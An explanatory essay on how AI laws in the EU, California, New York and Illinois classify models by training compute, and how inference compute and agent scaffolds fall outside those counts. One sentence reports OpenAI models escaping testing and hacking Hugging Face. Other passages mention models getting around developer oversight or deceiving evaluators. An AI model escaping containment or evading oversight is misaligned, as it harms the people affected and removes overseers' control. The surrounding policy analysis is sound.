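# AI laws triggered by training compute, and the capability they leave out: inference compute and agent scaffolds

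## What a training-compute threshold counts, and what happens after training

Several AI laws classify models by how much computation was used to train them. A model trained with more than a set amount comes under the law or is presumed risky. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in California's law on frontier models. Both figures are totals for the whole of training, regardless of how fast the machines run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens such a total to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common data-centre chip, performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. About 10,000 of those chips running at full theoretical speed would take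 a year to reach 10^26.

Training ends before the public uses the model. A customer can then let the model reason for longer, ask it for a thousand answers instead of one, or connect it to software that gives it tools, and it will often complete tasks it failed before. None of this changes the training compute that the law counts. It remains unclear how much capability the law misses as a result, and whether a statute could address this.

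### Training and running a model

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, used to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens and adjusts the weights a little at each step to improve its predictions. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to customers' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program or a second model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor answers that score well. The weights are fixed once training ends, and running the finished model to get an answer is called inference.

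Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the cost estimates that engineers still use. Sending one token through a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. That is a forward pass, and inference consists of nothing else. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much as the forward pass. Two plus four makes six:

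- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

Training a model with 10^11 parameters on 2 × 10^12 tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly an eighth of the EU's threshold and about an eightieth of California's. Generating a 1,000-token answer, a page or two of text, takes about 2 × 10^11 × 10^3 = 2 × 10^14 FLOP. The developer could therefore serve six billion such answers before total inference compute equalled training compute. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the total inference compute of a widely used system can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude.

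Both formulas are approximations, and the inference formula is less accurate for long texts. It leaves out the compute used to process earlier text, which Kaplan and colleagues drop because it is small when the text is short, but which grows with length. In the plain design they analysed, a model with an internal width of 12,000 would use as much compute on earlier text as on everything else once the text reached 144,000 tokens, doubling the compute per token. Long reasoning and long agent sessions can reach such lengths. The formula can also overestimate compute if it counts every parameter, because many current models use only some of their parameters for each token. For those models the count should cover only the active parameters, as *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on models for legal and news work, explains.

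### Getting more from the same weights

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which of two mortgages will cost less over ten years. The model can answer immediately, or it can use long reasoning, first writing out the interest year by year and correcting mistakes along the way. If this reasoning takes 30,000 tokens, the example model uses 6 × 10^15 FLOP on it, thirty times as much as for the 1,000-token answer.

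Repeated sampling means giving a model the same request many times and keeping the best result. A programmer who needs a function to sort messy dates can request a hundred versions, run each against a set of tests and keep one that passes. Generating a hundred answers of 1,000 tokens each takes 2 × 10^16 FLOP. The method requires a way to recognise a good answer. A program can test the date functions automatically, but a person would have to read all hundred versions of a wedding speech to choose the best.

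A scaffold is software around the model that supplies tools, memory or a loop of work. If a user asks a coding assistant why a web shop charges some customers twice, the scaffold lets the model open the shop's files, run the program, read the error message and try another repair. In a 2025 article with writers from Google DeepMind, the research group Epoch AI gave the example of Claude Code, which Anthropic built around its Claude models. Claude Code's gain in capability came from design and integration, with no further training compute. By the simple formula, a session that processed five million tokens would use about 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute used to train the example model.

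Builders can combine these methods. An agent can reason at length before every step, and its user can run ten agents on one task and keep the best result. But a scaffold contributes more than extra inference. Two scaffolds can use the same number of tokens and get very different work out of the same model, so even an exact count of inference compute would not measure system-level capability, meaning what the model can do with a given scaffold and compute budget. The scaffold's builder is also often a different company from the one that trained the model.

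In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found no treatment of inference in the EU's threshold, the since-revoked US reporting rule or Britain's emerging non-statutory code. Every duty in the three regimes depended on training.

### Inference inside a training run

A training-compute count includes inference done during training. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers to be scored, which takes the same forward passes, and the same compute per token, as answering a customer. If the example model wrote 100 attempts at each of a million problems, at 1,000 tokens an attempt, the sampling alone would take 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a little under 2% of its original training compute.

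Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, distinguishes inference during training from inference at deployment, and the same distinction applies to the law. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the AI Act, tells developers to count the forward passes that generate non-public synthetic training data, including data they discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Developers may leave out the compute for safety testing and for training a separate reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning. The count therefore omits some compute used in training, which the Commission defends partly on the ground that some of this work does not improve the model.

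*Thomson* counts training compute with the Commission's hardware method, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. Training the larger Thomson model took 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 44% of it for reinforcement learning. The total includes 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, close to 6%, for running a judge model that scored the answers. The method counts everything the chips did during those stages, whether they were writing answers or learning from them. However, training began from an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download, and the paper's table leaves out the compute used to train that model. Including it would make reinforcement learning's share smaller than 44%.

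Inference during training can also turn a temporary gain into a permanent one. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Its developers had the network play 25,000 games against itself, using a search procedure that ran the network thousands of times to look ahead. The search improved its play but required much more compute. They then trained the network to predict the moves chosen with search, so it needed less search to play as well, and they repeated the cycle. A language-model developer can similarly use a lot of inference compute to produce excellent answers and then train a model on them. Under the Commission's rule, the compute used to generate those answers would count toward the new model's total.

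Inference compute used in deployment cannot enter the count this way. The developer adds up training compute before deployment, and the amount of inference compute will depend on how much each user later chooses to use on each task. The same model might answer a trivia question one day and work through the night on a software vulnerability the next. Ord describes the existing thresholds as an attempt to regulate dangerous objects rather than dangerous uses of objects, so a count that rose with use would be a different kind of rule.

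### Why lawmakers settled on training compute

Much of the appeal of a training-compute threshold was that it could be applied before training. A developer planning a large run knows roughly how many parameters and tokens it will use, whereas a regulator who waits to test the finished model may be too late to ask for precautions during development. EU lawmakers make a similar argument in *Recital 112*, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website. They say training takes considerable planning, including allocating compute in advance, so a company can know that it will cross the threshold before it does.

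Heim and Koessler give the fullest defence of training-compute thresholds. They argue that developers can calculate compute cheaply, and that cloud companies can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model's design. Because reaching the threshold is expensive, the rule spares universities and small firms and applies to companies that can afford to comply.

In practice, estimates of training compute are uncertain. Thomson's developers put chip utilisation in one reinforcement-learning stage at 35%, give or take 16.5 percentage points. That margin makes no difference to a model far below 10^25 FLOP, but it could determine whether a model near the threshold crosses it. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* discusses a separate difficulty for outside verifiers, who have to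 deal with undeclared training runs as well as those that companies report.

Training compute gives regulators a rough indication of a model's ability. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute grows, provided the developer divides the compute sensibly between model size and data. By their fitted curve, ten times the compute lowers the error by about 11%. Practical skills improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites the early GPT-3 models, which scored near zero on arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP and then improved abruptly. Still, more compute generally meant a more capable model, and the EU's lawmakers claimed no more than this. *Recital 111*, on the European Commission's site, describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", according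 to the state of the art when the Act entered into force.

Focusing on pre-training was reasonable when the EU drafted the Act, because pre-training then made up 90 to 99% of all training compute, according to Epoch AI. Heim and Koessler argued for counting pre-training alone, since fine-tuning usually added about 1% (14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of) and since downstream companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so counting fine-tuning would mean re-measuring the model each time. That argument is much weaker now, because Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the compute for training models to reason was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- or fivefold a year.

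Heim and Koessler propose the training-compute threshold as a first filter, not a measure of danger. It is an easy way to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and tests of the model itself then determine which safeguards it needs. This answers the complaint that compute is a crude proxy, because a crude filter is acceptable if a better test follows. It is a weaker answer to the problem of inference, because a model that falls below the threshold also skips the better test, and regulators may never contact the people who later give that model tools and a large inference budget.

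### From the 2023 executive order to the current laws

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 put the first such threshold into effect. The order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies developing powerful general-purpose models to report their training plans, their protection of the weights and the results of their red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. As an interim threshold, until the department set its own technical criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order also covered computing clusters, based on their maximum speed rather than the total operations they performed, but their owners reported on the machines rather than on what a finished model could do with them.

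The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024 with a lower threshold of 10^25, and California's governor vetoed a state bill with a compute threshold the same year. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, but California later enacted a different law that kept the order's stopgap threshold of 10^26. New York amended its own act in March 2026 to align it with California's, and the changes take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. US federal agencies, by contrast, are to identify frontier models through classified tests of their cyber abilities, under an order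 that Trump signed in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the review that follows as voluntary.

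## California's 10^26 definition and the laws that copied it

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The companies it covers must publish documents about their models and report serious incidents, but they don't need permission to release a model. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how California is carrying out the law, describes the law's aim as generating evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. The state will therefore learn little about any model that falls outside the law's definitions.

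### What makes a model a frontier model

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which defines a foundation model as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Because the law counts both kinds of operation, a developer cannot lower its total by switching from floating-point numbers to integers (whole numbers).

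Under a further paragraph, the total includes operations from the original training run and from any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies" to an earlier foundation model. Any training the developer does after a model's release therefore adds to the total.

The legislature did not define "material modifications", so someone might argue that a scaffold is one. A court could accept that argument, but it looks weak because the paragraph measures computing power used to train a model, and both of its examples, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, change the weights. SB 53's definition of "deploy" also suggests that a scaffold is not a modification, because it lists use, modification, copying and combination with other software as separate things that a third party may do with a model. Long reasoning and repeated sampling look like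 use, and a scaffold looks like combination with other software.

### Who counts as a frontier developer

A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on it to meet the 10^26 threshold. Because the definition includes intended use, a developer comes under the law soon after it starts a run that it plans to take past the threshold, perhaps months before it has used that much compute. According to JD Supra's compliance guide *California SB 53*, the developer keeps its obligations for that model even if its later compute use drops. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

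Lawmakers narrowed the bill late in the session. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing that September, lists the changes they made to address opponents' concerns. They removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill's coverage, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. The enacted law still includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be needed.

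### Five situations

Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a chatbot, then another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning with mathematics and programming problems to teach it long reasoning. The total, 1.1 × 10^26, is above California's threshold, so the chatbot becomes a frontier model and its maker a frontier developer. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) warns of the same effect under New York's nearly identical wording.

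It is less clear which reinforcement learning compute counts toward the total. The compute for the model's own practice answers almost certainly does, since the training cannot happen without them. It is harder to say whether failed runs count, or a separate judge model that scores the answers. SB 53 has no item-by-item guidelines like the European Commission's. If a judge model had the same share of compute as in Thomson, close to 6%, counting it would move a developer from 9.7 × 10^25 to above the 10^26 threshold.

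A developer can let a model reason for longer without changing its weights, for example by raising its limit from 30,000 tokens to a million. This adds nothing to the compute count, so a model at 8 × 10^25 operations stays outside the law however much better it gets at hard problems. If the model was already over the threshold, the developer must decide whether the new setting makes it a "substantially modified version" of the old model, which would require a new transparency report. SB 53 has no test for this. Large developers must explain in their own published frameworks how they decide, so two companies could make the same change and only one of them report it. Smaller frontier developers do not have to write a framework.

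A customer who asks a model for 10,000 answers to one question is using the model, not training it, so nobody's legal status changes. If the model has 10^11 parameters and each answer is 1,000 tokens long, the job takes about 2 × 10^18 operations. That is one fifty-millionth of California's threshold, so adding it to the training total would make no practical difference. The law becomes uncertain only if the customer picks out the best answers and fine-tunes another model on them. The compute used for fine-tuning counts toward that other model's total. The compute used for generating the answers also counts if producing training data is part of training. The Commission's guidelines settle that question for the EU, but SB 53 leaves it open.

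A start-up might rent access to a large developer's model and build an agent system on it, with a web browser, a tool for running code and a program that splits each job among twenty copies of the model. SB 53 defines an "artificial intelligence model" as an engineered or machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. That definition could cover the whole agent system as well as the model inside it. On either reading, the start-up is not a frontier developer, because it has not used 10^26 operations to train anything.

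If the model is over the threshold, the developer that rents it out keeps some responsibility for how it is used, since renting it out counts as deployment. The definition of catastrophic risk covers foreseeable harm of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. It excludes harm from a model combined with other software only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A developer assessing its risks should therefore consider what its model might do in other companies' scaffolds. It is unclear how far that assessment must go, and SB 53 does not require the start-up to tell the developer what it has built. If the rented model is below the threshold, neither company has any obligations to the state.

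The hardest case is a third party that fine-tunes an open-weight model. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, thinks the statute seems to require the third party to include the compute used to train the original model, which it may have no way of doing. Alibaba has not disclosed the training compute of Qwen, its open-weight model, so regulators would lack the figure too. Curl also worries that companies like Airbnb, which uses Qwen extensively, might technically become frontier developers by fine-tuning it for customer service. But if only new compute counted, application companies such as Cursor and Harvey could deploy fine-tuned models near the frontier with little oversight.

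The definition of a frontier developer seems to resolve the Airbnb worry. It covers compute that the person has used or intends to use, and a company that fine-tunes a chatbot for customer service will have used a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations, so it could work on a frontier model without being a frontier developer. A regulator might reply that the definition refers back to the specification for frontier models, which adds up compute from every stage, so the original developer's compute counts too. That reading would make the words about the person's own use nearly redundant.

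An awkward result of the narrower reading, though, is that California could have a frontier model with no frontier developer. Suppose one company releases an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and another company adds 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The finished model has a total of 1.1 × 10^26 and arguably meets the definition of a frontier model, but neither company used 10^26 operations on it.

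SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* analysis describes a version in which fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have produced a new covered model. This rule would not have applied to the two companies above, because their starting model was too small, but anyone fine-tuning a larger model would have known whether the result counted as a new covered model.

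### Duties that continue after training

Once a developer is subject to SB 53, some of its duties cover how its models are used. A large developer's framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it reviews its safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house. The framework must also address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks.

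Frontier developers of any size must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, and large ones must include summaries of their risk assessments. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and a loss of control that causes death or injury. Either could result from a large inference budget or a clever scaffold, and developers would still have to report it.

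These duties do not specify how many tokens, attempts or tools a developer must give a model when testing it. A company could assess its model with a modest amount of inference compute, publish the result and comply, as long as it followed its own framework. The duties also apply only to models above the threshold. California encourages but does not require a frontier developer to report incidents involving its smaller foundation models. In August 2026, after its models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

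Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a commentary on the bill, objected that the bill appeared to hold a model's original developer responsible for modifications beyond its control, and proposed a one-sentence exemption for those made by unaffiliated third parties. The enacted text does not include that sentence, but it places the reporting duty on a frontier developer that deploys the modified version, which suggests that fine-tuning by an unaffiliated third party would not trigger the duty.

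SB 53's gap is therefore mainly in which models it covers. For a model over the threshold, the developer has duties that continue once the model is in use, though with a good deal of discretion. The law imposes no such duties for a model below the threshold, even if heavy inference makes it just as capable.

### What New York gave up

New York's RAISE Act originally had its own wording. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and according to Cooley, she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer almost word for word. Once the act takes effect, all five situations should have the same result in New York as in California.

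The original version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was narrower in one respect because it covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the compute had cost over $100 million. It was broader in another because it also covered models made from a frontier model by distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million. New York later dropped the distillation rule, which addressed a problem that Curl points out: the smaller model can rival the larger one with far less training compute. He suggests that California may need to count the larger model's compute as well.

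It also dropped a clause that dealt directly with inference and scaffolds. The original act required large developers to write and implement a safety protocol, including a detailed testing procedure. The tests had to examine whether a model could be "executed with increased computational resources" or "combined with other software" in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. Training compute and cost still determined which models the act covered, but developers of covered models would have had to consider what a customer could do with more inference compute or better tools. The amendment repealed the entire article, and the replacement has no equivalent clause.

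The amended act gives a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, which California's law does not give its agencies in the same form. The office may consider additional reporting requirements that further safety and transparency. It could perhaps ask large developers what inference budgets they tested, but it could not lower the threshold, which is in the statute. From 2028, the office must report every year on any changes it recommends to the act.

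### Illinois and its shorter wording

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same 10^26 threshold and the same rule for adding up later training. But it defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", without California's phrase about what the person has used or intends to use. Since the specifications include the original training run, Illinois has a better argument than California for treating a third-party fine-tuner like Airbnb as a frontier developer.

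Illinois also requires annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state. The auditor checks whether a large developer has complied with the law's framework and disclosure rules, and may see unredacted documents. But the audit provisions do not require the auditor to test the model with more inference compute than the developer chose.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and from 2029 a state agency must include any recommended updates in a yearly report. The law does not require a separate review of the definitions, which an earlier bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), would have assigned to the Department of Innovation and Technology.

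### California's yearly review

SB 53 does have one. Under section 22757.14, the state's Department of Technology must consider each year whether the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer still reflect the technology. Curl describes the department as able to update the definition, but it can only send recommendations to the legislature. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* has the five matters it must take into account:

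- similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations, with a duty to align with a federal legal definition as far as that suits the purposes of SB 53
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- how well a company can tell, before it starts to train or deploy a model, whether the law will cover it
- how complicated it is to work out who and what the law covers
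- whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer

The last three favour training compute, since they match the practical advantages its defenders claim for it. A threshold based on inference at deployment would do worse on all three, and many separate companies would hold the records needed to verify it.

The department only has to weigh these factors, so it could recommend a less convenient definition if it thought the present one was out of date. The words "train or deploy" also allow for a test of the finished model, since a developer would learn the result before release. The review covers only the three definitions, so a testing duty like the one New York abandoned would need a separate proposal.

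The department also faces pressure to cover fewer models. In August 2026 the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* argued that training compute measures reasoning models poorly, because they use much of their compute to answer queries. It also warned that the threshold would soon catch too many models. Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A higher threshold would relieve the developers of those models but exclude more models whose abilities depend on heavy inference.

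The California Department of Technology accepted public comments on the definitions until 1 June 2026, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, which tracks the filings, listed none as of 7 August 2026, and no news of the report had appeared by early December. Meanwhile, the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

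## The EU AI Act: a compute presumption backed by a capability test

The EU can apply the AI Act's strictest rules for models to a model below its training compute threshold, whereas California would have to change its statute to cover one below its own. EU lawmakers treated training compute as evidence that a model is about as capable as the best in existence, so other evidence of that capability can also bring a model under the rules. This should help with models whose abilities depend on heavy inference, although the power seems to have gone mostly unused so far.

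### The presumption and the test behind it

The Act's rules on models apply to general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. As a rough guide, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the threshold at 10^23 FLOP of training compute for models that generate text or speech, or that generate images or video from text. The duties are fairly light for most of these models and heavier for those "with systemic risk".

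The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* (official text as of 27 July 2026) makes systemic risk depend on "high impact capabilities". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP.

The definition in Article 3(64) compares a model with the most advanced models, and the Commission expects the bar to rise as those improve. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and with a day of reasoning per problem it matches what the best models could do a year ago. It could still fall short of the definition, because today's best models would also do better with a day of reasoning per problem. The definition also doesn't specify how much inference compute either model should get in the comparison. And because it covers only the leading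 models, it can leave out a model that is dangerous but less capable than they are.

In principle, the capability test applies without a Commission decision. A provider (the Act's word for the company that puts a model on the market) has the heavier duties as soon as its model meets the definition. But a developer below 10^25 FLOP has few criteria for judging whether its model does. Article 51 calls for evaluation with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", which the Commission is to specify in delegated acts, rules it makes itself but the European Parliament or the Council can block. Until it adopts one, according to a footnote in the guidelines, a provider must notify the Commission only if its training compute crosses 10^25 FLOP or it modifies an already covered model so heavily that it becomes the new model's provider. A developer that trained a highly capable model with 9 ×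 10^24 FLOP would have no duty to notify.

### Arguing a model out of the category

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold, or after it learns that the model will. Since providers estimate total training compute before training, the Commission can receive the notice before there is a model to test.

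The provider may attach arguments that its model is an exception. The provider carries the burden of proof, and the best argument is that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission asks for actual or forecast benchmark results and strongly advises adding anything else that bears on capability, including the expected context length and the tools the model will use. It does not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model. The heavier duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments.

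An exemption can also lapse. The provider must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. Suppose a company gets an exemption based on a model's benchmark scores without tools, then sells the same model inside an agent that scores far higher. The Commission could plausibly call that a substantial change, though its guidelines do not cover this case.

### Bringing a smaller model in

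The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Annex XIII of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters
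- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy
- the types of input and output, for example biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its scalability and the tools it has access to
- the model's reach in the EU market, where the law presumes a high impact at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

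The list does not include inference compute, and its mention of tools is the closest it comes to covering scaffolds. The Commission could still rely on benchmark results that a model achieved with long reasoning. Under the criterion for reach, it could also designate a cheap model of modest size for its impact if thousands of companies build agents on it, even if its raw scores are lower than those of frontier models.

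The Commission designates the model, so the duties fall on the model's developer, not on whoever built the capable agent. They start when the Commission informs the developer of the designation. The developer must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

The Commission can also change the general rule. Under Article 51(3), it must adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds and add benchmarks or indicators when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware only as examples of relevant developments, so the growth of inference could presumably count as well.

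### What goes into the total

EU lawmakers wrote that cumulative compute covers activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities "prior to deployment". That phrase excludes the compute a model uses to reason at length for a customer, even though such reasoning contributes to what the model can do. The Commission's general rule, that providers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, would include this compute if read alone.

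A provider's own later training does count. The Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its large pre-training run until the end of its use, so the compute used to improve its reasoning in an update is added to the original total. If the provider starts from existing weights or merges several sets, the compute used to produce those weights also counts.

Under an exception to the rule on synthetic training data, providers may leave out the compute used to generate the data if it is publicly accessible, because such data may be impossible to tell apart from the rest of the public internet. On its face, the exception would let a developer use 10^24 FLOP to generate worked solutions, publish them, train on them and leave that compute out of the total.

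A distilled model can fall well below the threshold even when its parent is above it. Suppose a company trains a large model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the threshold, and uses it to generate 10^12 tokens of private training text for a smaller one. If the large model has 5 × 10^11 parameters, generating the text takes about 10^24 FLOP, and training a model with 10^11 parameters on it takes another 6 × 10^23. The Commission lets providers leave out the compute that trained the parent model, so the smaller model's total is 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth of the threshold. If the smaller model turned out nearly as good as its parent, designation would be the obvious way to apply the systemic-risk rules to it.

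The guidelines set out how the Commission will enforce the Act, but they do not bind the courts. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The one-third rule

The Act does not specify when a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider itself. The Commission considers it one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

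If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold: about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. Airbnb, fine-tuning Qwen, would therefore at least have a figure to use, which California's law does not provide.

A scaffold can never meet this criterion, because it adds no training compute. A modifier of a 10^11-parameter model trained with 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP would have to use more than 4 × 10^23 FLOP for further training.

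| What the other company does | Training compute added | Share of the original | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens | 6 × 10^19 | 0.005% | none |
| Trains the model on 700 billion more tokens | 4.2 × 10^23 | 35% | none |
| Builds a scaffold with a browser, a code runner and 20 copies of the model | 0 | 0% | none until someone uses it |
| Runs a million sessions in that scaffold, at five million tokens each | 0 | 0% | 10^24 |

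Only the company that trains on 700 billion tokens exceeds the threshold. The company running a million agent sessions uses more than twice as much compute, but its share stays at zero, however capable its agent is, because inference compute doesn't count.

The compute figure is only indicative, and the underlying test is whether capabilities changed significantly. However, the guidelines apply that test to modified models, and a scaffold does not modify the model, so adding one does not trigger the test.

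The rule does little even about fine-tuning. The Commission concedes that few current modifications may meet it and calls it "primarily forward-looking". The rule also creates a close parallel to California's problem of a frontier model with no frontier developer. If a second company adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10^24, it has added only 22% of the original compute and, by the indicative criterion, is not a provider. The Commission could still designate the model.

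### Models, systems and who owes what

The one-third rule reflects a distinction between models and systems that applies throughout the Act. A model becomes part of an AI system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface or tools. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, summarizes the law as regulating systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

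Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. The provider must also keep technical documentation and give companies that build on the model the information they need, though the Act waives these two duties for open-source models without systemic risk. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks throughout the model's life, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

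For AI systems, the duties depend mainly on purpose. The Act bans some practices, imposes transparency duties on some systems and sets detailed requirements for high-risk ones. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product or because Annex III lists its use. The high-risk rules apply from December 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2028 for regulated products.

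A start-up might rent a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and build an agent that searches software for security flaws. The model's developer has the systemic-risk duties. The start-up is responsible for the system, but finding flaws in ordinary business software is probably not a high-risk use. If the start-up adapted the same scaffold to screen job applicants, the system would be high-risk, because recruitment is on the Annex III list. The stricter rules could therefore apply to the recruitment tool but not to the security agent, however capable the agent is.

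The developer is still responsible for considering what its model might do when the start-up uses it. The developer must document its model for companies that build on it, but the chapter on general-purpose models does not require those companies to tell the developer what they have built.

A scaffold builder can become a model's provider without training anything, but only in an unusual case. If the model's developer has clearly excluded the EU market, and another company builds the model into a system and sells it there anyway, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. The rule is meant to ensure that someone is responsible for every model on the EU market, so it applies regardless of how capable the system is.

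### How hard a developer has to test

For models above the threshold, the most specific material on inference is in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission released in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. The code's safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), concerns only providers of models with systemic risk, and its signatories recognise that it does not cover AI systems. EU rules come closest to system-level capability where the signatories recognise that a risk assessment should consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the system architecture, the other software around the model and the computing resources available at inference.

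An appendix to the chapter covers elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the appendix's requirements. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods and try to avoid both underestimating a model and being deceived by it. The testing must match what potential misusers could do and the setting in which the developer expects people to use the model. Examples of how to do this include adjusting test-time compute (another name for inference compute), scaffolding, tools, rate limits and fine-tuning.

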